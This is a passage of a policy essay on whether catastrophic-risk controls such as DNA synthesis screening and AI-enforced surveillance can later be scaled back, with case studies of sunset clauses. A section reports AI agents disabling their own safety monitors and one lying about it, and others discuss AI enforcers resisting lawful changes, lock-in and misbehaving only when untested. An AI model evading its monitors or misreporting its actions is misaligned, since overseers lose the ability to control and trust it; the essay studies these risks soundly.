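Control of the list is shifting to the federal government. Under the 2024 framework, providers chose their own screening tools and could exempt sequences that matched the definition of a hazard but posed no known risk, without waiting for the government. Under the policy that replaced the framework in November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will maintain both the list and the method for deciding what goes on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear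 and biological security, describes this arrangement in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Its account mentions a review of the whole policy at least every four years but no procedure for a scientist who wants NIST to remove an entry.

How easily NIST could remove an entry would depend on why it was listed. The EBRC (2025), a consortium for engineering biology, recommended moving beyond lists of regulated organisms to a definition based on the hazard of the sequence itself. Suppose a listed bacterium has a gene for digesting sugar. Showing that the gene is harmless may not be enough to remove it from a list based on organisms, but it would be enough if the list covered sequences because of what they do. However, a list based on function can also grow faster, because it can include a dangerous sequence from an unregulated organism.

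### What American rules require in late 2026

The new policy, issued on November 5, 2026, takes effect in stages and comes fully into force in October 2027. It still applies only to people and organizations that receive federal life-science funding, but it is stricter than the framework in several ways.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening tool | The provider's choice | One that NIST has verified |
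| Proof of compliance | Mostly the provider's own word | NIST tests of screeners and suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesis machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions offline |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

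王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article based on a report in *Science*, collects American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had too little money and time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States, leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and does not address ways of altering organisms without synthesizing DNA. She considers screening one tool among many and would also put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too.

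Congress has not extended the rules to private buyers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. Two bipartisan bills would move in that direction. One of them, introduced on August 31, had not moved past a House committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the bills, cover every supplier, and have the Commerce Department write binding rules and review them every two years.

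### Whether narrow rules are easier to correct

The history of DNA screening supports part of the claim. The White House replaced an entire set of screening rules about two and a half years after issuing it, without changing the controls on nuclear material or anything else. The new rules were stricter, though, so the case shows that people can revise a narrow control but gives little evidence about whether they will scale one back.

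Being easy to repeal is also a weakness if the control is needed. NTI lists among the policy's limitations that a future administration could revise it. A law would be more durable but also harder to correct. Regular reviews would help, but industry might resist repeal. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Major American suppliers already support a law covering the whole market. They have good reason to, because companies that screen currently compete with companies that save money by not screening. But once they had paid for the required systems, they might also want to keep a rule that made it expensive for new competitors to enter.

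Separate national rules let people compare how different approaches work. Hopkins examines parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. If one country screened shorter sequences and its laboratories suffered long delays, the others could see that before adopting the same rule. Hopkins also expects foreign companies to adopt American standards so they can sell to American customers. That would close some gaps without a treaty or a world government, but it would leave fewer differences to learn from.

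Even narrow screening involves some secrecy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while access stays cheap and easy for legitimate users. It also wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might miss something. This secrecy is reasonable, but it also prevents customers and voters from finding out which companies are failing. Publishing the overall failure rate and giving the names only to inspectors would preserve some accountability.

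Even if those goals were met, screening would fall far short of the near-perfect prevention needed in Bostrom's worst cases. If 80 percent of providers screened and 90 percent of those caught a dangerous order, 28 percent of all providers would still miss it. That may be good enough while making a pathogen also takes rare skills and every attempt risks a report to the FBI, but not if thousands of people could do the rest at home. AI biological design tools may also help people evade screening. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A watermark might help providers trace a design, but only if the designer had used a tool that added one.

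Narrow controls can also accumulate. A government might track DNA orders this year, laboratory equipment the next and computing hardware after that, with separate records and a good reason for each. Legislators could repeal any of these controls separately, but if nobody reviewed them together, the country might end up with something close to general surveillance that no one had voted for. A periodic review of all the controls together would be sensible.

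The most serious limitation is that some black balls might have no bottleneck. Nobody can license every owner of glass and batteries, and Bostrom's policy summary mentions mass destruction with "readily available materials." Defensive technology might still work against such a threat if someone had already developed and distributed it. Otherwise, a world with only narrow controls would have to improvise a much broader system, perhaps in days. Bostrom argues for starting early to avoid that situation.

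How much this counts against the narrow approach depends on how many of the plausible black balls could be made without rare equipment, materials or skills. Nobody knows, though a partial version of Ćirković's map might narrow the range. Narrow controls offer much of the protection of a universal regime if nearly all black balls need something scarce, and they leave people far freer to change their minds. But if many don't, being able to repeal a rule next year is worth less, because the greater danger is not having a rule in time.

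## Whether AI enforcement would make the rules more or less changeable

A government that had to improvise a broad monitoring system in a few days would rely heavily on AI. A government that had built its system years earlier would too, because it couldn't hire enough people to watch 8.2 billion others. The effect on the rules would depend on what the AI did. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, AI classifies footage and helps to watch the officers, but a human officer decides how to respond. A later system might also investigate suspects and make arrests. Eventually AI might decide what the rules should be.

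### Watching, enforcing and deciding

Imagine that the ban on glass is no longer necessary, and that a legislature has voted to lift it.

If AI only classifies footage, lifting a ban is fairly easy. Officials can tell the freedom officers to ignore alerts about glass, and the arrests will stop that day, even if programmers need another month to update the software. The officers can also soften a ban that is still in force. If many of them think it is foolish, some will let people keep their window panes, and politicians may find it easier to repeal a rule that is only partly enforced.

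If AI also investigates and makes arrests, an official change could take effect faster. One update could reach every police drone in the world overnight, while retraining human officers might take months. But unofficial change would disappear, because software that follows the list has no discretion unless its designers gave it some. If an update removing glass from the list failed, or somebody withheld it, the software would also keep arresting people for owning glass.

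If AI decides the rules, people who want to lift a ban have to persuade the system or overrule it. Governments might still be tempted to give it that job, partly because technology could change too fast for periodic reviews to keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a review every four years, like the one planned for American DNA screening, would have to catch up with 40 years' worth of new technology each time. But the paper argues against leaving all such decisions to future AI systems.

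The need for secrecy also makes AI reviewers tempting, because a human reviewer might reveal the recipe for a weapon. An AI reviewer could study the recipe, publish a verdict, and then be replaced by an earlier copy of itself that had never seen it. This would be an advantage over a rotating panel of human experts, but the public would still have to accept a verdict without seeing the reasons.

### How goals could outlive the people who set them

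*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AI could freeze an institution's rules. "Lock-in" means that an institution or set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One of its sample goals is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

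The argument has five steps.

1. Store the goal. A written constitution leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An institution could instead store an AI that had discussed the purpose of the rules with the founders and worked through many difficult cases. Whenever a dispute arose, it could start a fresh copy and ask for a ruling.
2. Protect the copies. Computers can store the same data several times and use whatever most of the copies agree on. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of three copies would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in distant places protects them from fires and earthquakes.
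3. Replace the human staff. AI systems that share the goal take over the army, the police and the administration. The institution no longer has to find new recruits who believe in its mission as strongly as the old ones did.
4. Check for drift. A system that works in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might alter its goals. The institution can regularly reset it to a tested state, put it through simulated crises, and have less experienced copies review its decisions. For an important ruling, it can brief several fresh copies with the same evidence in different orders and treat any disagreement as a warning.
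5. Prevent rivals from growing. An institution that starts with military and economic dominance can run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and can use them to stop anyone from building a competing power.

Finnveden and colleagues compare this with the reasons governments have fallen or changed in the past.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | Steps that would remove it |
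|---|---|---|
| A leader's death | Successors to Stalin and Mao relaxed their rule | Stored goals, protected copies and staff that do not age |
| Enforcers who refuse orders | Soldiers join a coup or decline to stop one | AI police and soldiers that share the goal |
| Foreign rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | World dominance and the prevention of new rivals |
| New technologies and ideas | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Checks for drift and, in the extreme, a halt to research |

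A global surveillance regime would have no foreign rivals even without AI, and Bryan Caplan worries about that absence of rivals. Freeing rulers from death might matter less than it seems. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. But that figure covers only individual rulers, and a stored goal could preserve an ideology through many changes of ruler.

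The paper presents its arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution as solid. It expresses less certainty that people could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from shifting, because its analysis cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. It expresses the most confidence that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since the institution could avoid drift by giving up economic growth and new ideas.

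A surveillance regime could easily take that last option, because it would already have the power to ban research. If a philosophical argument kept causing its AI systems to disagree about their goals, the regime could forbid people to pursue that argument. Maxwell Tabarrok expects such a government to suppress inventions that might enrich its rivals. A regime that relied on AI systems would have a reason to suppress ideas even without rivals, and the people trying to change its rules would be the most likely to need those ideas.

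*AGI and Lock-in* argues that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. It concedes that almost nobody might want an institution they could not later change, but points out that nobody would have to choose permanence all at once. An institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to extend its life to a few centuries. A legislature might approve better backups one year and automated policing the next, without ever voting on whether the regime should be permanent.

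### An obedient police force

A surveillance regime would be a serious problem even if it lasted only a century rather than a million years, because almost everyone who had agreed to it would be dead by then. Replacing human enforcers with AI may do more to make a regime last that long than storing its rules perfectly.

Bostrom imagines a ruler with an AI police force who would have no revolts to fear and no need for human workers, because robots could easily replace them. Bostrom thinks such a ruler would often have less motive for mass killing, because the police could keep him in power without it and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost.

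This is somewhat reassuring about mass killing, but it offers very little reassurance that people could change the rules. A ruler who doesn't need workers or willing soldiers has less reason to bargain with them, so people could be prosperous and still have no way to get a ban lifted.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same reasoning to ordinary dictators, who depend on supporters who could desert or overthrow them. AI that obeyed the dictator would remove this dependence. The regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of it. An obedient force could also change hands suddenly if hackers took it over, or if an insider at the company that built it had hidden instructions in the software.

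The paper treats surveillance as both a danger and a protection. Governments could use AI to search huge amounts of data for dissenters, and developers are testing AI as a lie detector. The same tools might identify bioterrorists or a group plotting to seize power. Monitoring could therefore help protect a democratic regime from its own officials, but only if someone outside their control monitored them.

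A regime might be able to survive with much less than total surveillance. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution would probably mainly have to stop people from acquiring extremely destructive weapons and from escaping into space beyond its reach. The paper also considers assigning a human-level AI to watch each person. At 2022 prices, renting enough computing power would have cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 per person per year, more than 600 times the $140 Bostrom used for the Panopticon. If the price of computing fell at past rates, the cost would reach $140 in about 11 to 36 years.

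How little monitoring would be enough is still an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, lists about 400 research questions. One is how little intervention in other countries, such as AI surveillance, would keep the world stable. Another is how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism. Barnett and Scher mark both as questions that researchers cannot usefully tackle yet.

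Both questions belong to a scenario that they reject as reckless, in which the United States races to build superintelligent AI and uses it to dominate other countries. If the project succeeded, they say, people could leave the question about surveillance to the AI. In effect, AI would decide how closely to watch everyone.

They favor a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development until it is safe to continue. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in as medium even under this plan, because governments would have to centralize control over computing power. They list as an open question how a halt could survive short-term changes in domestic politics. The question is reasonable if one country's election could restart a dangerous race, but a rule that survives elections is also harder for voters to correct.

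### An enforcer that keeps an expiry date

The reliability that makes an AI enforcer frightening could also protect limits on the regime. Human officials may want to keep emergency powers past their end date, out of caution or to protect their jobs. An AI system could be instructed to stop on a certain day unless the legislature voted to renew the powers, and it would have no livelihood to protect. If it followed those instructions faithfully, it would be harder to persuade to continue for another year than a department of loyal officials.

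Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for an institution to resist all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. One of their example goals is to ensure that people make future decisions democratically. They also observe that a regime could prevent revolutions while still letting the population change the system by voting.

A stored AI might be especially good at stopping officials from stretching the law, as the US government did when it used the Patriot Act to collect everyone's phone records. If Congress had explained its intentions to an AI before the vote, and the AI had controlled access to the records, it might have refused to release them. But sticking to those intentions could do harm in a later case that the lawmakers had not foreseen. Courts sometimes improve a law by reading it in a way the lawmakers would have disliked, and the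 AI might block that too.

A global regime would be easier to negotiate if rival governments trusted its expiry date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could verifiably bind their automated armies to a treaty, or have "treaty bots" enforce it. If AI could enforce an expiry date in the same way, a country that feared permanent surveillance might agree to 20 years of it, because it would not have to rely on other governments to end the surveillance.

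As the paper notes, such an agreement could continue indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it. The founders could avoid this with a clause releasing both countries whenever both asked. But they would have to include it at the start, since a system built to resist tampering might not let them add it later.

An AI enforcer that strictly obeyed an expiry date could also stop monitoring in the middle of an attack, if the attack prevented the legislature from meeting to renew the regime. A short automatic extension would help, although officials might then try to manufacture emergencies to trigger it.

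### Who can change the instructions

An AI enforcer could protect the procedure for amending the rules or make the rules impossible to amend, depending on who could change its instructions and whether it accepted lawful changes.

If the officials who run the regime can edit the AI's instructions by themselves, the expiry date gives little protection, because they can delete it before it takes effect. This might be easier than extending a regime run by people, since changing a line of software requires less cooperation than persuading thousands of officers to keep working after their authority has lapsed.

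A mistaken ban lasts as long as the enforcer does if nobody can edit the instructions, or if the enforcer treats every proposed edit as a fault to repair. The checks for drift make the second case a practical danger, because a fresh copy that has only the original rules might classify the repeal of the glass ban as the kind of departure it was supposed to catch. The founders would have to store the amendment procedure as part of the goal, so that obeying a lawful repeal counted as following it.

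The public would be best protected if changing the rules required approval from several independent bodies, as Bostrom suggests for operating the system itself, and the AI enforcer complied once they approved. But the AI would still have to determine whether a change was lawful, because soldiers could force legislators to vote for it or a president could forge the result.

Suppose that over a century, people lawfully adopt ten amendments and would-be dictators attempt two fraudulent ones. If the enforcer has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging each, it has about a 40 percent chance of blocking at least one genuine amendment and about a 10 percent chance of accepting at least one fraud. Accepting a fraud may be the worse error, because people can vote again after a wrongful refusal, while a dictator could use a single fraudulent amendment to abolish voting.

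This seems to favor a strict enforcer, but only if its mistakes are independent of one another. If it has misunderstood the procedure, it will probably refuse the same amendment every time, and consulting more copies will not help because they share the misunderstanding. People would then need a way to switch it off without its agreement. Whoever could do that would have great power over the regime and would need oversight too.

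In a November 2026 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. This principle would rule out a surveillance regime with an AI enforcer that refused every change, and probably one with an AI enforcer that had the final say over the rules. It would not settle which humans should be in control. A president who personally controlled a robot police force could satisfy it as easily as a legislature with the power to repeal bans.

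### Agents that weakened their own monitors

People who fear that AI enforcement would make the rules permanent and people who hope it would make an expiry date trustworthy both assume that AI systems will reliably do what the regime's founders intended. The AI systems of 2026 do not always do what people intend. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents running on OpenAI's models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

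The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, which had been instructed not to send messages on a workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI also saw several other agents launch software with the monitoring turned off. OpenAI could not determine whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade oversight.

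Either explanation would matter to a surveillance regime. If officials told an AI enforcer to reduce false alarms, it might do so by disabling the system that recorded its mistakes. The false denial is a reason not to rely on an enforcer's report that it has stopped monitoring people after the expiry date. Independent inspectors would have to examine the cameras and computers.

*Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 by the Anthropic team that studies how the company's AI models work inside, says that alignment training, which aims to make AI behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly." Attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Poor generalization is a particular problem for amendment procedures because a regime would rarely use them. An AI enforcer might handle millions of ordinary cases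 correctly and still fail at the first repeal of a major ban.

These incidents do not show that an AI enforcer would try to seize power or resist a lawful change. They happened during coding jobs inside one company, and a few cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. A government would presumably test a worldwide enforcer much more thoroughly and keep its monitors where it could not alter them. But the enforcer would make so many decisions that even a low failure rate would produce many failures. If it made one decision a day about each of 8.2 billion people and got one in a million wrong, it would make 8,200 mistakes every day.

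Unreliable AI would weaken the argument that a regime could preserve its founders' goals for millions of years, but it would not necessarily make the regime easier to end. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that if people keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without learning to align them, AI with goals nobody chose could end up ruling permanently. The incidents of 2026 are far too small to establish that this will happen. But if a malfunctioning AI enforcer already controlled the police, people might find it no easier to remove than an obedient one.

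A regime could practice changing its rules. Once a year, for example, the legislature might lift a minor ban and have inspectors check that the arrests stopped. This would reveal many ordinary failures, such as an update that never reached some of the drones. It would be weaker evidence of how the enforcer would respond to an order to shut down permanently. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system might recognize situations its testers cannot realistically simulate and misbehave only in those. The end of a worldwide regime would be very hard to simulate realistically.

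## Whether monitoring regimes and emergency powers get scaled back

Governments have shut down small monitoring systems and let emergency powers lapse. Maxwell Tabarrok thought temporary powers made sense only if there was a reliable way to take them back. Nobody can test in advance how a worldwide regime would end, but these smaller cases give some idea of how reliable the existing ways of taking powers back are.

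### American phone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk soon after September 11, 2001, on the president's authority. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covers "relevant" records. Julian Sanchez accused officials of stretching that provision. Phone companies handed over the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content, and the NSA kept the records for five years.

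The president, the court or Congress could have ended the program, but for years none of them did. Section 215 had an expiry date, but Congress repeatedly extended it. Few legislators understood that the government was using it to collect nearly everyone's records, and the public didn't know. A renewal vote is a weak check if most legislators don't know how officials are using the power.

That changed in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorized the program. Section 215 was due to expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed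 it. Congress let it lapse briefly, then passed the USA Freedom Act on June 2. The NSA stopped bulk collection that November.

A smaller program replaced it. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask, with the court's approval, for the calls of a suspect's contacts and of those contacts' contacts. Still, the agency received more than 534 million records in 2017, counting duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and began deleting everything it had collected under the new law. It stopped using the program early in 2019. According to the oversight board, the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information the FBI did not already have.

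The administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to make the authority permanent, in case it proved useful later. It was asking to keep a failed tool in something like Bostrom's standby mode. Congress could not agree on a bill, and Section 215 lapsed on March 15, 2020. An older and narrower law on business records came back into force, and the government could keep using the lapsed powers in investigations that had already begun.

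The case shows that security agencies can lose a power. But bulk collection lasted 14 years, and it took a leak, an unfavorable audit, a court ruling and a deadline to end it. Ending a program also doesn't guarantee that the surveillance ends. The NSA had dropped a similar program for email records in 2011, and The New York Times later reported that the agency had found other ways to get much of the same information, including collecting it abroad under looser rules.

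### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

A more valuable power has been harder to end. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), compared with 89,138 in 2013. They also collect the messages of Americans in touch with those targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

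Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal ran only to April 20, 2026. A five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal that President Trump wanted both failed in the House, so Congress passed a stopgap to April 30, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with stiffer criminal penalties for abuse, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and both chambers instead extended Section 702 for another 45 days.

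Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no evident background in intelligence, to oversee the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats who might have voted for an extension turned against it, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Some Republicans were uneasy too. In another NPR report, McDaniel (2026) quotes Senate Republican leader John Thune saying that the country did not need a "weaponized" director of national intelligence. Further attempts to extend the law failed in both chambers, Congress left town, and Section 702 lapsed on June 12. It had never lapsed before since passing in 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

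Legislators balked because they distrusted the person who would control the system, not because anyone had decided that the foreign threats were over. This is some comfort to supporters of strong but temporary powers, because it suggests that an expiry date can help protect against the danger that worries Sanchez most, a change in who controls the system.

But the collection did not stop. The surveillance court approves it for a year at a time, and had last done so in March. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps such orders in force until they run out, even after the statute behind them has lapsed. Companies still have to comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, more than nine months after the statute's expiry date. After that, without a new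 law, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Supporters of the program have used those months to look for ways to continue it. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so before Democrats take control of both chambers in January, by attaching the law to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act now because he expects Congress would pass "a very different 702" next year. Ron Wyden, a Democratic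 senator who has campaigned for a warrant requirement for years, says in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he has never felt so close to achieving real reform. As of November 18, congressional negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702.

The expiry dates may have done more to make the program accountable than to end it. FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. During that period Congress was deciding whether to renew the law, and in 2024 it wrote the FBI's stricter approval procedures into it. The deadlines were probably not the only cause of the drop, but they gave legislators the option of refusing renewal. Searches rose 34 percent to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office called a slight increase.

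### How often sunset clauses end a power

One American program that lapsed and another that might soon return are weak evidence of how sunset clauses usually work. The comparative evidence is also limited, and two studies seem at first to contradict each other.

The legal scholar John Finn compared antiterrorism laws internationally in 2010 and concluded that they hardly ever expire. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) agree in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, and call sunset clauses in emergency laws "remarkably ineffective." They give the example of the Patriot Act, 16 sections of which were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the act several times with very little evaluation, and made most of those sections permanent in 2006.

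By contrast, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary laws he studied from Israel's parliament did expire. Temporary laws also became more common, rising from 3.49 percent of all laws in the first parliament to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth.

The most likely explanation for the difference is subject matter. Bar-Siman-Tov counted laws of every kind, and few legislators worry about the end of a temporary tax rule. A legislator who lets an antiterrorism power lapse risks being blamed for the next attack. A surveillance regime would be much closer to the laws Finn studied than to the average Israeli one. Neither result gives a probability that could be applied to such a regime, though, because Finn's "extremely rare" is a judgment rather than a measured rate, and a law's expiry doesn't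 show whether another law took over its powers.

Several countries have ended a power and kept much of its substance.

- Britain began detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely under a 2001 law. Parliament renewed the power, and only a ruling by the country's highest court in December 2004 led the government to drop it. Control orders replaced detention in 2005, and a milder set of restrictions replaced control orders in 2011.
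- Canada's House of Commons voted in 2007 to let two antiterrorism powers expire, one for compulsory questioning and one for preventive arrest. Parliament brought both back in 2013.
- France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, two years after the Paris attacks, as a new law made some of the emergency powers part of ordinary policing.
- Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency temporary powers to question and detain people in 2003. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that the expiry date would have little effect and that politics would decide the matter. In 2020 Parliament abolished the detention power, which the agency had never used, and widened the questioning power.

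Renewal is not always a failure. When Britain's restrictions on suspects came up for renewal in 2016, PSA Parliaments pointed out that they might simply be useful, since the home secretary had imposed six new ones in three months. The better test is whether legislators seriously examined the need for the powers. In 2003 only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the debate on renewing indefinite detention, one of them the minister proposing it, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders. Of 88 binding counterterrorism measures that the European Union adopted between 2001 and 2013, a third had no formal review clause, according to a study cited by the University of Birmingham.

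A sunset clause can increase emergency powers, because legislators accept measures they would have rejected as permanent. Molloy and colleagues call the clause the spoonful of sugar that helps such laws pass. They recommend that the law itself require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes on renewal.

Some sunset clauses have worked as written. The American Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired on March 3, 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, as Prospect recounts. Adams had just lost an election, and the winner's party hated the law. Parliament passed Britain's Coronavirus Act in about four days, and most of the Act's temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022, by which time most voters wanted the restrictions to end.

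### Two clocks

Even a sincere expiry date may not be enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a legislature votes every five years on whether to renew a monitoring power, and each vote has a 95 percent chance of renewing it. The chance that the power survives all ten votes over 50 years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 percent chance that somebody captures the system and uses it for oppression. The chance of going 50 years without a capture is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, also about 60 percent.

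The similarity arises because a 1 percent yearly risk of capture adds up to 4.9 percent over five years, almost the same as the 5 percent chance that a vote goes against renewal. If non-renewal and capture are independent until one of them happens, and a captor never lets the power lapse, there are three possible outcomes after 50 years.

| Renewal votes | Still in force, not captured | Lapsed before any capture | Captured before any lapse |
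|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years, 5% chance of refusal | 36% | 31% | 32% |
| Every five years, 25% chance of refusal | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| Every year, 5% chance of refusal | 5% | 79% | 16% |

(Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.) Either a more skeptical legislature or more frequent votes would roughly halve the chance of capture. But the benefit of yearly votes depends on legislators making a fresh decision each time. If annual renewal became a formality with a 1 percent chance of refusal, the risk of capture would return to about 32 percent.

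These percentages and the assumptions behind them are invented. The model treats the chance of refusal as constant, although a legislature would be much less likely to refuse just after an attack and perhaps more likely after a scandal. It treats every lapse as final, but the Canadian case shows that a lapse can be reversed. It also assumes that a capture is permanent, as the skeptics fear, though most tyrannies so far have not been.

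Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A government that wanted to misuse the system would start trying to influence the renewal vote before it had full control, perhaps by using the monitoring to gather information on legislators. The vote would then be weakest as a safeguard in the years when people most needed one. The prospect of a distrusted official in charge could also make renewal less likely, as it did in June 2026, but the opposition could still block a bill then.

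An expiry date also ends only the legal authority for monitoring. Somebody still has to turn off the equipment. An AI enforcer might do this more reliably than officials whose jobs depend on the monitoring, but no enforcer could stop a legislature from passing the same law again.

### TraceTogether

Singapore went further and shut down a tracking system that nearly everyone carried. The government launched TraceTogether as a phone app in March 2020 and later added small wearable tokens for people who couldn't or didn't want to use the app. The devices exchanged coded Bluetooth signals with others nearby and deleted their records of these exchanges after 25 days. If someone tested positive for COVID-19, health officials could collect that person's records to find who had been nearby. The system recorded far less than Bostrom's freedom tag would, but few democracies or near-democracies have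 come closer to having a whole population carry a tracking device.

Ministers promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister, answering a question in parliament, said the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, because the criminal procedure code let them demand almost any data. The police had already used this power once, in a murder case. The minister responsible for the system admitted that he had not thought of the code when he made the promise. By the time parliament was told, more than three-quarters of residents had joined the system, many because of the promise.

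The admission came less than ten months after the launch, and apparently nobody had planned the change. An older, general law applied to the new data. A global regime would have the same problem in every country where the police had broad powers to demand evidence, unless its founders overrode those powers from the start or made the data unreadable without several parties' consent.

Public anger led the government to pass a law within a month. The law kept the new police use of the data but limited it to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. It also required officials to delete the data once the system was no longer needed, but let the government that ran the system decide when that was.

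Singapore dropped most check-in requirements in April 2022 and shut the system down in February 2023, asking people to return their tokens. The health ministry said it had deleted the identifiable contact data, but that the police would keep data from the murder case. It also kept people's registration details so that it could restart the system quickly if a dangerous new variant appeared.

This is the best evidence that rulers sometimes give up monitoring. The governing party had held power since before independence and had a large parliamentary majority, so no rival forced it to act. But the decision was easy because everyone could see that vaccines had made the disease less deadly, other countries were reopening, and the checks were a daily nuisance and a cost to business in a city that depends on trade and visitors. With a system that quietly monitored for a weapon nobody had invented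 yet, the danger would never visibly pass, and people might hardly notice the system if it used sensors already on the walls.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

Within a single country, a majority can usually repeal what an earlier majority passed. A global regime might work more like the United Nations Security Council, which has 15 members. Its decisions need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision by voting against it.

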